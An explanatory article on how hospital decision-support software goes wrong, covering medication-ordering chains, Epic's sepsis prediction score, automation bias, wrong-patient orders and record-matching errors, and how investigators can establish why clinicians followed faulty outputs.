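# When hospital software is wrong and staff follow it: automation bias and the design of overrides

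## Decision-support software in hospitals and the ways it goes wrong

An electronic health record is the software that holds a patient's notes, orders, results and medicines and passes them to the hospital's other systems. Clinical decision support is software that advises on the care of a particular patient, and it ranges from simple drug-allergy warnings to AI models that estimate which patients are about to deteriorate. Its output is anything it shows or does, such as an alert, a score, a dose, a summary or a block. Clinicians sometimes act on outputs that are wrong. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. The other is that a nurse or doctor may doubt an output but follow it anyway because an override (acting against the output or continuing past it, where the system allows this) is unavailable, slow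 or risky for the clinician.

### One order from the record to the pump

Suppose a doctor in an American hospital orders an infusion of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots but causes bleeding if the dose is too high. The dose depends on body weight, and someone in the emergency department typed the patient's weight in pounds into a field meant for kilograms, so the record shows 154 kg for a person who weighs 70 kg.

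The doctor fills in a structured order form that offers common doses and frequencies. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023) compares American hospitals with Helsinki University Hospital and credits electronic ordering with removing errors caused by handwriting and transcription. The heparin order is legible, but the dose is 2.2 times too high because the form took the weight from the record.

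Drug alerts then compare the order with the patient's allergies, other medicines, age and kidney function, and with dose limits. Each comparison is only as reliable as the entry it uses. A per-kilogram limit lets the heparin through because the overstated weight raises the dose and the limit by the same factor. A fixed maximum dose might stop it.

A pharmacist then reviews the order before anyone can dispense the drug. In Helsinki, however, this review covers only certain orders, on weekdays, and often happens after the nurse has given the medicine. Shermock and colleagues report that doctors and nurses there want it at weekends too, after seeing analyses of severe ordering errors. The review is valuable, but the pharmacist mostly reads the same record as the doctor. An independent check does not rely on the data or software being checked, so even a careful pharmacist who works from the patient's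 recorded weight cannot independently check that weight.

The dispensing cabinet on a ward releases only medicines that a doctor has ordered and a pharmacist has verified, except for a few urgent ones, such as antidotes, that nurses can remove by override. But the drawer holds the right vial only if someone stocked it correctly. In *The Role of Bar Coding and Smart Pumps in Safety*, Rothschild and Keohane (2008) describe how staff at an Indianapolis hospital gave newborns a thousandfold overdose of heparin in 2006 by using the wrong concentration. Three of the newborns died. They write that such overdoses mostly happen where vials of different strengths are kept in patient areas and so bypass the pharmacist.

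At the bedside, the nurse scans the barcodes on the medicine and the patient's wristband. The scan checks the patient, drug, dose, time and route against the order, so it works only if the order is correct and the wristband is on the patient. In a study that Rothschild and Keohane summarise, nurses overrode barcode alerts for 10.3% of the medicines they charted, and the researchers counted 15 kinds of workaround, including attaching patient barcodes somewhere other than on the patient. The causes included unreadable labels, missing wristbands and flat batteries.

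The last system is the infusion pump, which holds a library of drugs with limits on dose and rate. An insulin rate of 20 units an hour might trigger a soft stop, a warning that the nurse can override, and 200 units a hard stop, which the nurse cannot override alone. The pump cannot detect the wrong drug in the bag, the wrong concentration or the wrong patient. The magazine American Nurse points out that look-alike names and multiple concentrations make a wrong choice more likely when the nurse has to pick the drug from the library by hand. A two-way link between pump and record removes that choice by sending the order straight to the pump, but Giuliano, Mahuren and Balyeat (2023) write in *Data-based program management of system-wide IV smart pump integration* that American hospitals have implemented such links poorly. With the link, the heparin error would also reach the patient without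 anyone retyping the number and perhaps questioning it.

So the chain protects well against slips made after the order, but poorly against mistakes already in the order or the record behind it. This fits Helsinki's experience. After the hospital adopted its new system, errors in giving medicines fell noticeably, while ordering errors rose and became more visible (staff had under-reported them before).

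### Rules, scores and language models

The drug alerts and pump limits in this chain are fixed, written rules, such as one that triggers a warning whenever a clinician orders penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy to it. When a rule misfires, an engineer can find the line responsible, and the rule will keep misfiring in the same way until someone corrects it.

A statistical risk score combines many entries in a patient's record into one number, using weights fitted to past patients. The hospital picks a threshold above which the number triggers an alert. Even a score that works as designed is wrong about some patients, so one bad alert proves very little. Only a count of right and wrong results over many patients can show whether the score is any good.

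Language-model assistants produce text such as chart summaries, answers to questions and lists of possible diagnoses. Their characteristic error is the confabulation, a fluent but false statement. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on infectious-disease consultation, attributes users' failure to catch these errors to their deference to automated aids. Using an accurate model also doesn't automatically make a doctor as accurate as the model. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviews a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The figures are dated, since GPT-4 is now several generations old and the trial used written cases, but the gap between the model and the doctors using it remains important.

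### Four kinds of fault

The fault in the heparin example is wrong input data, which can occur without a typing error. Helsinki's earlier record system made it easy to skip a proper review of what patients took at home, and the home medicine lists contained major discrepancies. The present system builds the inpatient list from the home list, which forces staff to do the review but also means that any remaining mistake can pass directly into the orders. Wrong input data also includes wrong-record errors, in which one patient's data are stored under another's name.

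Software can give wrong results from correct data if one of its rules or settings is wrong. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied one risk score in four American health systems and calculated the threshold that would catch 60% of cases in each. The threshold was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, the software would have caught fewer than 60% of cases there without showing an error message.

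Missing output is harder to notice, because a screen with no warning looks the same to a busy clinician whether the software found nothing or lacked the data to check. The same score is unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count has come back, and its developer recommends disregarding scores from that period. Depending on the site, between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis met the criteria for it within that hour and without a count.

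The remaining fault is an inaccurate model, one that ranks patients badly even with correct data and a sensible threshold.

### Epic's sepsis score

Sepsis is a response to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American maker of electronic health records, released a score from 0 to 100 meant to predict sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

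The early results, though now dated, explain the reputation of Epic's sepsis prediction score. In 2021, University of Michigan researchers tested the first version on more than 38,000 hospitalisations and measured an area under the curve of 0.63. Epic had claimed at least 0.76 in its information sheet. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, at a threshold of 6, the score missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis and set off alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients. Only 183 of the sepsis patients it flagged had not received timely antibiotics.

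Epic disputed this in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and had left out the tuning that precedes real use. It added that staff might otherwise have missed those 183 patients. The last point is fair, but the threshold objection is weak. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing more cases, when the model already missed two-thirds of them, and the AUROC already covers every possible threshold.

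In its analysis, Epic identified sepsis cases from hospital billing and dated their onset by the clinician's first intervention. A Michigan researcher granted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that this analysis was not wrong on its own terms; the two sides defined the onset of sepsis differently.

When sepsis onset is dated by what clinicians do, a model can get credit for detecting sepsis they already suspect. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect on 77,582 hospitalisations. The first version of the model reached an AUROC of 0.87 using every score up to discharge, and 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When scores from after clinicians had begun ordering tests or treatment for sepsis were also excluded,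 it fell to 0.47, which is no better than chance. Much of what the score had picked up was apparently the clinicians' own suspicion, recorded as orders, so a high score would not have been a fully independent second opinion.

A score that predicts poorly may still help if it prompts someone to check the patient. Epic (2021) pointed to an independent study in which its warning led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes.

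Epic released a second version in 2022. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, and hospitals can now retrain the model on their own patients. Wong, who had co-written the critical 2021 study, and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters. It performed better, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 across the four health systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This answers most of the objection that the model's scores reflect suspicions clinicians already had, but some of the objection may still hold. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that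 the AUROC at Mass General Brigham fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test, a common step in a sepsis work-up.

False alarms remain the main problem. In the four-system study, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients went on to develop sepsis at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. Wong and colleagues suggest silencing repeat alerts for some hours to reduce the burden, but *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution. The study tested the second version, without local training, at three Boston-area hospitals. The model reached 0.86 when judged by each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when judged hour by hour, which is closer to how clinicians meet the alerts. At the hourly level, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. Muting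 alerts for eight hours after each alarm lowered the hourly figure to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later correct ones. Local training seems to help a good deal, as the four-system study used it and found 0.75 to 0.85 for individual scores over a 12-hour horizon, though the methods differ too much for a clean comparison.

TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from a meta-analysis. Epic replied that most of the underlying studies had tested its first-generation models, and later results support the company's reply. However, more than 100 health care organisations were still running the original version in August 2025. The four-system study did not measure whether the second version reduces patient deaths.

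### Automation bias, complacency and alert fatigue

Research on how people respond when automated systems are wrong began largely in aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how pilots used automated cockpit aids. They suggested that people hand over to the machine both a task and the responsibility for it, according to PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*. Mosier and colleagues defined automation bias as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", a definition quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*.

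Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is taking a wrong action because the software advised it, such as giving antibiotics to an uninfected patient after a sepsis alert. An omission error is failing to act because the software gave no warning, such as missing a septic patient in the first hour, before the software has produced a score.

Automation complacency is a failure to monitor a system closely enough. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch a system's mistakes when it has generally been reliable, when they are juggling several tasks and when their shift is nearly over. A nurse who no longer glances at the pump because it has never been wrong is complacent, while a doctor who reads the alert, examines the patient and then defers to the alert shows automation bias. The distinction is not sharp, and Raja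 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review of the aviation and laboratory research that both depend on how people allocate their attention and that experts are prone to both.

Alert fatigue has the opposite effect from automation bias. Staff pay less attention to warnings because most have proved irrelevant, so they dismiss correct warnings along with wrong ones. The same person can show both in a single shift, clicking past pop-ups all day and then assuming an order is safe because no pop-up appeared.

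### Believing an output and complying with it

The people described so far rely on the software or have stopped attending to it, but others follow it while thinking it is wrong. In The Hospitalist's *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, Dr. Patel, a hospital doctor in Illinois, describes opening a chart, seeing a sepsis banner and asking why the alert had fired, when the question should have been what was happening with the patient. In that case, the doctor was starting to believe the software. But Patel has also seen clinicians hesitate because they were uncomfortable overriding a recommendation, not because they were unsure about the patient. If they give way, they show compliance without trust, which means following an output they doubt because overriding it is impossible, difficult or risky.

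Dr. Brodkin, who defends decision support in the same article, says alerts help hospitals learn by recording when a concern arose. That record also gives a doctor who doubts an alert a motive to comply, because a dismissed alert may look damning if the patient later dies, whereas an unnecessary course of antibiotics seldom draws comment. The chart shows an alert followed by a prescription whether the doctor believed the alert or not. Pointing out that most sepsis alerts are false might change the next prescription from a doctor who believes them, but a doctor who complies despite doubts already knows this.

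## Finding and correcting data filed under the wrong patient

Wrong-record errors, which can involve orders as well as data, happen in three ways. A clinician can open the wrong chart and write in it. Matching software, which decides whether a new arrival already has a record, can merge two people's records or split one person's record in two. A software defect can also show or store one patient's data in another's chart, even when everyone uses the program correctly. Nearly all the trials concern clinicians opening the wrong chart, and the remedies that work for that problem do little about matching errors and nothing about defects.

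### Counting orders in the wrong chart

Hospitals used to learn of these errors only when someone reported one. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports suggested that an average hospital had nine wrong-patient orders a year. Jason Adelman, a doctor now at Columbia, and his colleagues instead looked for traces of the errors in the record system's own logs. They reasoned that a doctor who cancels an order and promptly places it for someone else probably had the wrong chart open. They called the resulting count the retract-and-reorder measure. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, describe the database query behind it, which works roughly like this:

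1. Take every order that a person placed, with its time, clinician and patient. Leave out batch orders and orders that the computer generated.
2. Keep those that the same clinician cancelled within 10 minutes.
3. Of these, keep the ones that the clinician then placed for a different patient within the next 10 minutes.
4. Count what remains and divide by the total number of orders.

If a doctor orders potassium for Mr Adams at 9:00, cancels it at 9:04 and orders it for Mr Brown at 9:06, that counts as one event.

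To test the reasoning behind the query, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, phoned clinicians soon after it flagged them and confirmed 170 of 223 events (76%) as wrong-patient orders. A typical false alarm occurs when a doctor cancels a duplicate order and then happens to order the same thing for the next patient. Using this measure, they estimated that 5,246 wrong-patient orders were placed in four hospitals in 2009, and that one in six clinicians had placed at least one. Columbia University gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. The rate seems fairly stable, since the 2018 data in Spector and colleagues work out to about 54 per 100,000 in a large health system, though that figure is based on a longer time window.

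The phone calls also showed that interruptions explained 80.6% of the errors. Designers had commonly assumed that doctors were clicking on the name next to the one they wanted, but this explained only 10.6%.

The measure counts only errors the clinician noticed within minutes, which is a serious limit. An order that nobody notices is the most likely to reach the patient, and it leaves no such trace in the log. Spector and colleagues defend near misses as a stand-in for harmful errors because both follow the same causal path. That is plausible for interruptions, but the measure is harder to interpret in trials, because anything that changes how quickly doctors notice their mistakes also changes the count. A design that only helped them catch errors after signing would look harmful. The evidence is also narrow. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, a review,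 found 15 studies, all American and ten from a single site.

### Trials of alerts, open charts and photographs

In the 2013 trial, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and followed them through 901,776 ordering sessions. One group saw an alert with the patient's name, sex and age, and dismissed it with a click. Another had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before reaching the order screen. The third ordered as usual. The alert reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16%, and typing the details reduced them by 40%. Typing probably worked better because people can click without reading, but to type a patient's age they have to look at or recall the patient.

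Re-entry takes time. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) gives the delay in Adelman's trial as 6.6 seconds a session. A later trial found about 90 wrong-patient sessions per 100,000. At that rate, re-entry would prevent about 36 errors per 100,000 sessions and take 183 hours of clinicians' time, or about five hours for each error prevented. In an emergency department, where errors are more frequent, it would take closer to three hours per error. Clinicians would have caught all of these errors anyway, so the case for re-entry depends on its also preventing errors that nobody catches. The 2016 project introduced re-entry in one emergency department and recorded a 35% fall in wrong-patient errors over eight weeks, with a delay of about four seconds for practised users.

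Another proposed remedy is to let doctors open only one chart at a time, so that they don't lose their place among several. The SAFER guides, the American government's safety recommendations for electronic health records, advised this in 2016 based on expert opinion. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, then randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians in New York to a limit of one open record or four. The rates of wrong-patient orders in the two groups did not differ significantly. Over about 4.5 million order sessions, they were 90.7 per 100,000 sessions with the one-record limit and 88.0 with the four-record limit.

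The trial is less decisive than its size suggests, because clinicians who could open four records still completed 66% of their sessions with only one open. The emergency departments provide a better test because that figure was 35% there, and the two groups' error rates were still almost identical (157.8 and 161.3). *Limiting the number of open charts does not impact wrong patient order entry* (2020) also found no benefit when 13 emergency departments cut the limit from four charts to two.

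The limit also did some damage, as doctors working under such limits resorted to colleagues' log-ins and spoken orders. *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) gives this, along with the trial results, as the reason the revised SAFER guide drops the limit. Hospitals in a large federal payment programme must assess themselves against the SAFER guides every year, so for some years the government was asking them to consider a restriction that probably did no good.

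The revised guide puts more weight on photographs. Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, studied about 2.6 million orders in a Boston emergency department. They found 133 events per 100,000 orders when the chart showed the patient's face and 186 when it did not. Photographs were not assigned at random, and the sickest patients were less likely to have one. Doctors also made fewer wrong-patient errors with those patients, which made photographs look less useful than they were. After adjustment, the reduction in odds grew from 28% to 43%. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found a similar reduction of 40% in a children's hospital system.

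A randomised trial by Adelman's team has since supported these results. It compared no photograph with a photograph in the banner at the top of the chart, in a pop-up that the doctor had to click, or in both. AHRQ, the American agency that helped pay for the trial, reports in *Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety* that all three displays significantly reduced wrong-patient orders, but it does not give the size of the effect. Adding the pop-up to the banner brought no significant further benefit, and Adelman advises against the pop-up because of alert fatigue. A banner photograph takes none of the doctor's time, so it is a better first choice than re-entry. The difficulty is getting the photographs, since only about 40% of patients had one when the trial began.

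Photographs help less with newborns, who look alike and often share a surname and a placeholder first name. *Risk of wrong patient orders among multiple vs singleton births* reports 66.0 wrong-patient events per 100,000 orders for twins and other multiples in intensive care, compared with 41.7 for single babies. Naming babies after their mothers ("Wendysgirl" instead of "Babygirl") reduced the odds of an error by 36% in one unit, according to Columbia University, and American hospitals have had to use distinct names since 2019. Decentrialz, a trial directory, describes a randomised trial in which parents choose a symbol that appears on the baby's cot and in the chart.

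### Matching software that picks the wrong person

When a patient arrives, the software searches for an existing record by name, date of birth, address and any identity number. If it misses the record, staff create a duplicate that lacks the allergies and results in the old one. If it finds another patient's record instead, the two patients' histories start to mix. Some record numbers contain a check digit, computed from the other digits so that most typing errors produce an invalid number, but this check can't detect a valid number that belongs to another patient.

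England gives each patient a ten-digit NHS number for life, but patients can still be matched to the wrong record. *Local integrated investigation pilot 1*, from England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes how this happened to a 75-year-old woman in 2021. Her granddaughter rang for an ambulance and gave the first two of the woman's three names. The woman's date of birth was 1 January, which is common in South Asian families whose older members never had an exact date registered. The national database returned a different woman with the same two names and the same birthday. The addresses differed, but the call handler accepted the match.

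From there the wrong NHS number travelled with her. The ambulance crew saw two different addresses on their tablet and pressed a button to make them match. They usually did this, because a mismatch nearly always meant that the patient had moved or was staying with family. "If I've got an NHS number, I think that's the right patient anyway," a crew member told investigators. Trusting the number in this way is automation bias, though it is a reasonable habit most of the time. The hospital receptionist noticed two patients with similar details and asked the crew, who reassured her because they had an NHS number. Hospital policy required staff to check the address before giving anyone a wristband, but in practice they checked only the name and date of birth, which did little to distinguish these two women.

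More careful staff might still have made the mistake. When the ambulance service later searched with all three names, knowing about the error, it got the wrong woman again and needed several attempts to find the right one. The service now plans a yes/no prompt asking crews to confirm the patient. This closely resembles the click-through alert in Adelman's trial, so the service should expect a modest benefit at most. The revised SAFER guide recommends warning staff when another patient has a similar name. The English system had no such warning, which would at least have given the call handler new information.

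Nobody knows how often this happens in England. The hospital found 38 reported incidents in a year. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which succeeded HSIB, found 171 serious incidents nationally in just under six years and concluded in 2024 that services underestimate the risk. The NHS had already declined to act on an earlier recommendation because there was too little evidence that the problem was big enough to justify the money. But American hospitals also appeared to have few such errors until someone searched the logs, so low counts from voluntary reports are a poor reason for not measuring how often they occur.

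### Defects that put data in another patient's chart

Data can end up in the wrong patient's record even when staff do everything right. Pennic (2014), in *FDA Recalls McKesson's Anesthesia Care for False Patient-Matching*, reports a Class I recall, the most serious kind, of software that keeps anaesthetic records. A user had reopened a patient's case and found data from another case in it. The software also warned anaesthetists about harmful drug reactions, so a mix-up could have affected those warnings as well as the data on display.

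Two recall notices from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describe heart-testing software that could file a report under the wrong patient. In *Class 2 Device Recall Merge Cardio software* (2016), a user could confirm a report that carried another patient's details, and the software then saved it in that other patient's record. In *Class 2 Device Recall Case Cardiac Assessment System* (2021), which covers GE Healthcare's exercise tests, a certain sequence of events made one patient's report appear in another's record. The FDA attributed both defects to software design.

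A doctor might catch the mistake in a GE report by reading the heading, if it still showed the name of the patient the report belonged to. But a Merge report had the wrong patient's details on it, so its heading would match the chart it was in.

Repairs can also be slow and incomplete. GE's recall covered 11,295 devices and stayed open for almost five years, until January 2026. The company could patch only machines with newer versions of Windows. It first told hospitals to keep the other machines off the network. Three weeks later, it told them to restart those machines before exporting tests by hand, a safeguard that depends on technicians remembering to do it.

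Photographs and identity prompts do not help when data is filed under the wrong patient, because the doctor has the right chart open. The retract-and-reorder measure does not detect these errors either.

### A kidney result under the wrong name

Suppose a fault in the link from the laboratory stores patient A's creatinine result under patient B. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove, so a high level means they are working badly. A's level is a healthy 1.0 mg/dL. B, a 70-year-old man who weighs 72 kg, has failing kidneys and a true level of 3.5 mg/dL.

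B has a blood clot, and his doctor orders enoxaparin, an anticoagulant that leaves the body through the kidneys. The dosing software estimates his kidney function with a standard formula, which for a man is (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine). The estimate is 70 ml a minute with A's creatinine result, but would be 20 with B's own. Below 30, doctors normally give the treatment dose once a day instead of twice, so the software recommends double the daily amount B should have, and he may bleed.

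As in the heparin example, the drug alert and the pharmacist both use the same wrong entry, so neither detects a problem. The nurse scans the wristband and the syringe, and they correctly match, because the patient is B and the order is for him. A palm scanner or a photograph would also confirm that he is B. These checks verify the patient's identity, but the error is in his chart.

Adding more checks of this kind makes the system seem safer than it is. If three checks each caught nine in ten errors and failed independently, only one error in a thousand would get past all of them. But when all three use the same misfiled creatinine value, they fail together and nearly always miss the error.

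Catching the error takes an independent check. B could mention that he has kidney disease. A doctor might notice that his creatinine was 3.4 last week and wonder how it recovered, or send a fresh sample. In radiology, *Lessons Learned in Change Management in Deploying Novel Informatics Solutions* describes a useful check in which staff photograph the patient along with each X-ray. The photographs revealed X-rays stored under the wrong patient and, in at least one case, helped technologists work out whose they were. This works because the photograph is attached to the X-ray itself and not just to the chart.

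Patient A is also at risk, because his doctor sees no result and may assume that the laboratory is slow or nobody took the blood.

The English case shows that checking prescriptions against a faulty record can cause the error the check is meant to prevent. For her first week in hospital, the woman received the right medicines because a doctor had based her prescriptions on the supply her family brought in. On day 7, a pharmacy technician did the routine check against her family doctor's records, but the NHS number led to the other woman's list. Because the two lists differed, staff concluded that the prescriptions were wrong, and a doctor replaced them with the other woman's medicines.

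She refused to take them, and HSIB could not establish why. The next day a pharmacist noticed an unfamiliar inhaler by the bed, opened the box of medicines from home and found a prescription slip with a different NHS number on it. The slip came from outside the hospital's systems, which had failed to detect the error for eight days.

### Staff who notice and cannot correct it

By then several people had noticed signs of the error. The granddaughter says she told emergency staff that the address was wrong, though the notes do not mention it. At 3:30 a.m. on day 5, she pointed it out again to a nurse, who corrected the address and the family doctor's practice on the paper front sheet and left a note asking the ward clerk to change the computer record during the day, but nobody did. The nurse had acted sensibly, but the correction depended on someone else, and the medicines check two days later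 used the uncorrected record.

The ambulance crew could do even less, because their software did not let them edit a patient's details. They could reject the match, but HSIB heard that this was difficult once the system had identified someone. Such restrictions prevent mix-ups that free editing would cause. But staff who cannot correct a record also need a quick way to warn others about it, and without one they end up following data they doubt.

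Staff can also miss a misfiled record because a wrong address looks trivial. Ward staff had seen wrong addresses before, and those patients had moved, so the nurse corrected the address and left the NHS number beside it unchanged. When an address or family doctor doesn't match, staff should consider whether the whole record belongs to someone else.

Families who report a possible mix-up may not get it resolved. HSSIB describes a man with bladder cancer who arrived for an examination and was told that the hospital had cancelled it because he "had just had one". He had not, but another patient had the same name. His wife raised her concerns with two hospitals and his family doctor, and when he died she still had little assurance that anyone had dealt with the inconsistencies. The organisations said that such errors are hard to find when two patients have similar names, ages and illnesses.

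### Correcting the record

The revised SAFER guide recommends that hospitals monitor identification errors and quickly fix failures to keep one record for each patient. Weatherford and colleagues list both recommendations as strong, meaning that studies link the practice to improvement. HSSIB suggests that England's regional health boards make sure organisations work together after a misidentification to learn why it happened and correct the records. These recommendations are aims more than instructions, but the cases above suggest the following procedure.

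1. Stop. Hold any dose, test or procedure that relies on the doubtful data, for both patients if you know who the other one is. If treatment cannot wait, base it on an examination and fresh tests. In the kidney example, the nurse holds the next enoxaparin dose and calls the doctor.

2. Confirm identity by an independent check. Ask the patient or a relative to state the full name, date of birth and address, and don't read the details out for them to agree with, because people do answer to other people's names. Then compare the NHS or record number with a source from outside the hospital, such as a repeat prescription. Compare every digit, since HSSIB found staff matching only the last four. A newly printed wristband proves nothing, because it comes from the suspect record. If the doubt concerns a result and not the person, take a new sample and label it at the bedside.

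3. Mark the record as suspect. The warning has to appear on screen, in both patients' charts, where the night shift and the pharmacist will see it. Ideally it also stops dosing software and risk scores from using the disputed entries. Many systems may have no such function, in which case the ward needs to phone the pharmacy and the laboratory. A note on paper failed in the English case.

4. Separate the data. This is a job for records staff working with a clinician who knows the patients, and they have to go entry by entry. Moving the whole admission across would not have worked for the woman in England, because an emergency doctor had written the other woman's diabetes and broken hip into the same notes as her own symptoms and medicines. Where nobody can tell whose an entry is, leave it marked as uncertain. Keep the original entries in an audit trail, so that others can later see what clinicians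 saw when they made their decisions.

5. Trace every copy. In that case the wrong details passed from the emergency call system to the ambulance tablet and on to four hospital programs, as well as the wristband and printed sheets. Correct the source first, or the next automatic update may bring the error back. Then look for anything that software calculated from the bad data. B's chart would still contain a false kidney estimate and a dose recommendation after someone had moved the creatinine result to A. Letters and summaries sent to other organisations need correcting there too.

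6. Review the care already given. Go through what each patient received, and what each missed, from the time the data first mixed. B needs an examination for bleeding and A needs his result. Tell both patients or their families what happened. If the cause was a defect and not a slip, the same sequence of events has probably affected others, so search for them and report the fault to the manufacturer.

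The English hospital did much of this promptly once the pharmacist found the error. It corrected the prescriptions, apologised to the family and reviewed both women's records under its existing procedure for "confused records". A nurse on the night shift should have had a way to start that procedure three days earlier.

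## Establishing why a clinician followed wrong software

The chart does not show whether a clinician believed the software, so an investigator has four explanations to test. The clinician may have believed the output. The software may have had no override, or the clinician may have lacked permission to use it. Overriding may have taken too long. Or the clinician may have been afraid of blame or of defying a superior.

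Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can do harm. For example, a hospital might remove a block because it seemed to force staff to follow the software. If staff actually followed the software because they believed its output, the hospital loses a safeguard and staff still believe the output.

### Evidence for each explanation

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
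|---|---|---|
| The clinician believed the output | They voiced no doubt at the time, or had a doubt and dropped it once something reassured them | More accurate output, and an independent check before staff act |
| No override, or no permission | An account with the same role cannot get past the output, or policy reserves the decision for someone else | Add the override, widen the permission, or name someone who can authorise it at any hour |
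| Overriding took too long | The steps needed more minutes than the clinician had, and staff override more on quiet shifts than on busy ones | Fewer steps, more staff, or a quick way to pause treatment while someone checks |
| Fear of blame or of a superior | Staff shared doubts with each other but not with seniors, and the last person who objected suffered for it | Protection for people who object, and a route that bypasses the superior concerned |

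Investigators can start with permission because it is the easiest to test. The investigator logs in to a test copy of the system with the same role as the clinician and tries to do the right thing, such as changing the dose or dismissing the alert. Reading the policy is not enough, because it may allow an override that the screen does not offer. Sometimes the screen lets a nurse dismiss an alert even though a protocol still requires the nurse to give the treatment.

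The logs may show whether the clinician tried to override the software. A clinician who opened the override window and closed it again probably doubted the output but met an obstacle. If the clinician never opened the window, they may have believed the output, or they may have learned long ago that trying to override it was pointless.

To test whether a clinician lacked the time to override the software, investigators can add up how long the required clicks, phone calls and waiting would have taken on that shift and compare the total with the time available. Lack of time is a poor explanation if an override took ten seconds, but a good one if it required a call to a doctor who took 40 minutes to ring back.

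What the clinician believed at the time is harder to establish, because everyone interviewed afterwards knows the outcome. A nurse may sincerely remember having more doubt than she did, or deny having any for fear of looking negligent. Evidence from before the harm was discovered, such as a remark to a colleague, a note, or a record of opening a drug reference, is therefore more useful than any interview. In interviews, it helps to ask first what the clinician expected to happen to the patient, and only then about the software.

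The most useful question for establishing whether a clinician followed the software out of fear is whether managers thanked, ignored or reported the last person who objected. Someone outside the line of management should ask several staff separately, since people act on what they think happened. A clean disciplinary file is weak evidence that staff felt safe objecting, because a ward where nobody dared to object would have one too.

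More than one explanation can be true. For each, the investigator can ask whether the clinician would have acted differently if that obstacle alone had been missing. The investigator should also test the explanations separately for each person, because a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse can pass on the same error for different reasons.

### The antibiotic overdose at UCSF

In 2013, staff at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) gave a 16-year-old patient, Pablo Garcia, 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived. Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, interviewed the nurse and made the case the core of his book *The Digital Doctor*. He argued in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows* (2015) that if it could happen with the best system money can buy, it could happen anywhere.

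The doctor meant to order one 160 mg tablet, but an input error changed the order to 38½ tablets. *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (Association of Health Care Journalists, 2015) reports that the system produced alerts, but the doctor reconfirmed the order and the pharmacist processed it. Clinicians there often overrode alerts because there were so many, and the system did not distinguish grave errors from trivial ones. Wachter, quoted on the blog Rough Type, says a pharmacy robot then filled the order without a pharmacist taking part in that step.

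The doctor and the pharmacist overrode alerts that were right. This is alert fatigue, and making overrides easier would have made it worse. They needed fewer alerts, and a much more forceful one for a dose 38 times too high.

The nurse, Brooke Levitt, followed the wrong output even though she had a doubt. In WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), Wachter recounts that the dose seemed large to her, that the head nurse was busy, and that the barcode scan then confirmed the dose. Levitt also wondered whether the boy was in a research programme.

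*Permission.* A nurse can hold a dose and phone the pharmacy, so a missing override does not explain what she did.

KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015) summarises the hospital's own analysis, which found that the nurse was working on an unfamiliar floor and that the pharmacy was too busy. She had been on the staff for only about ten months, according to O'Reilly's *The Nurse*, an extract from Wachter's book. All of this made it harder to ask. But she unwrapped every tablet by hand, which must have taken about as long as a phone call. The lack of someone she felt free to interrupt was probably a bigger obstacle than the lack of time.

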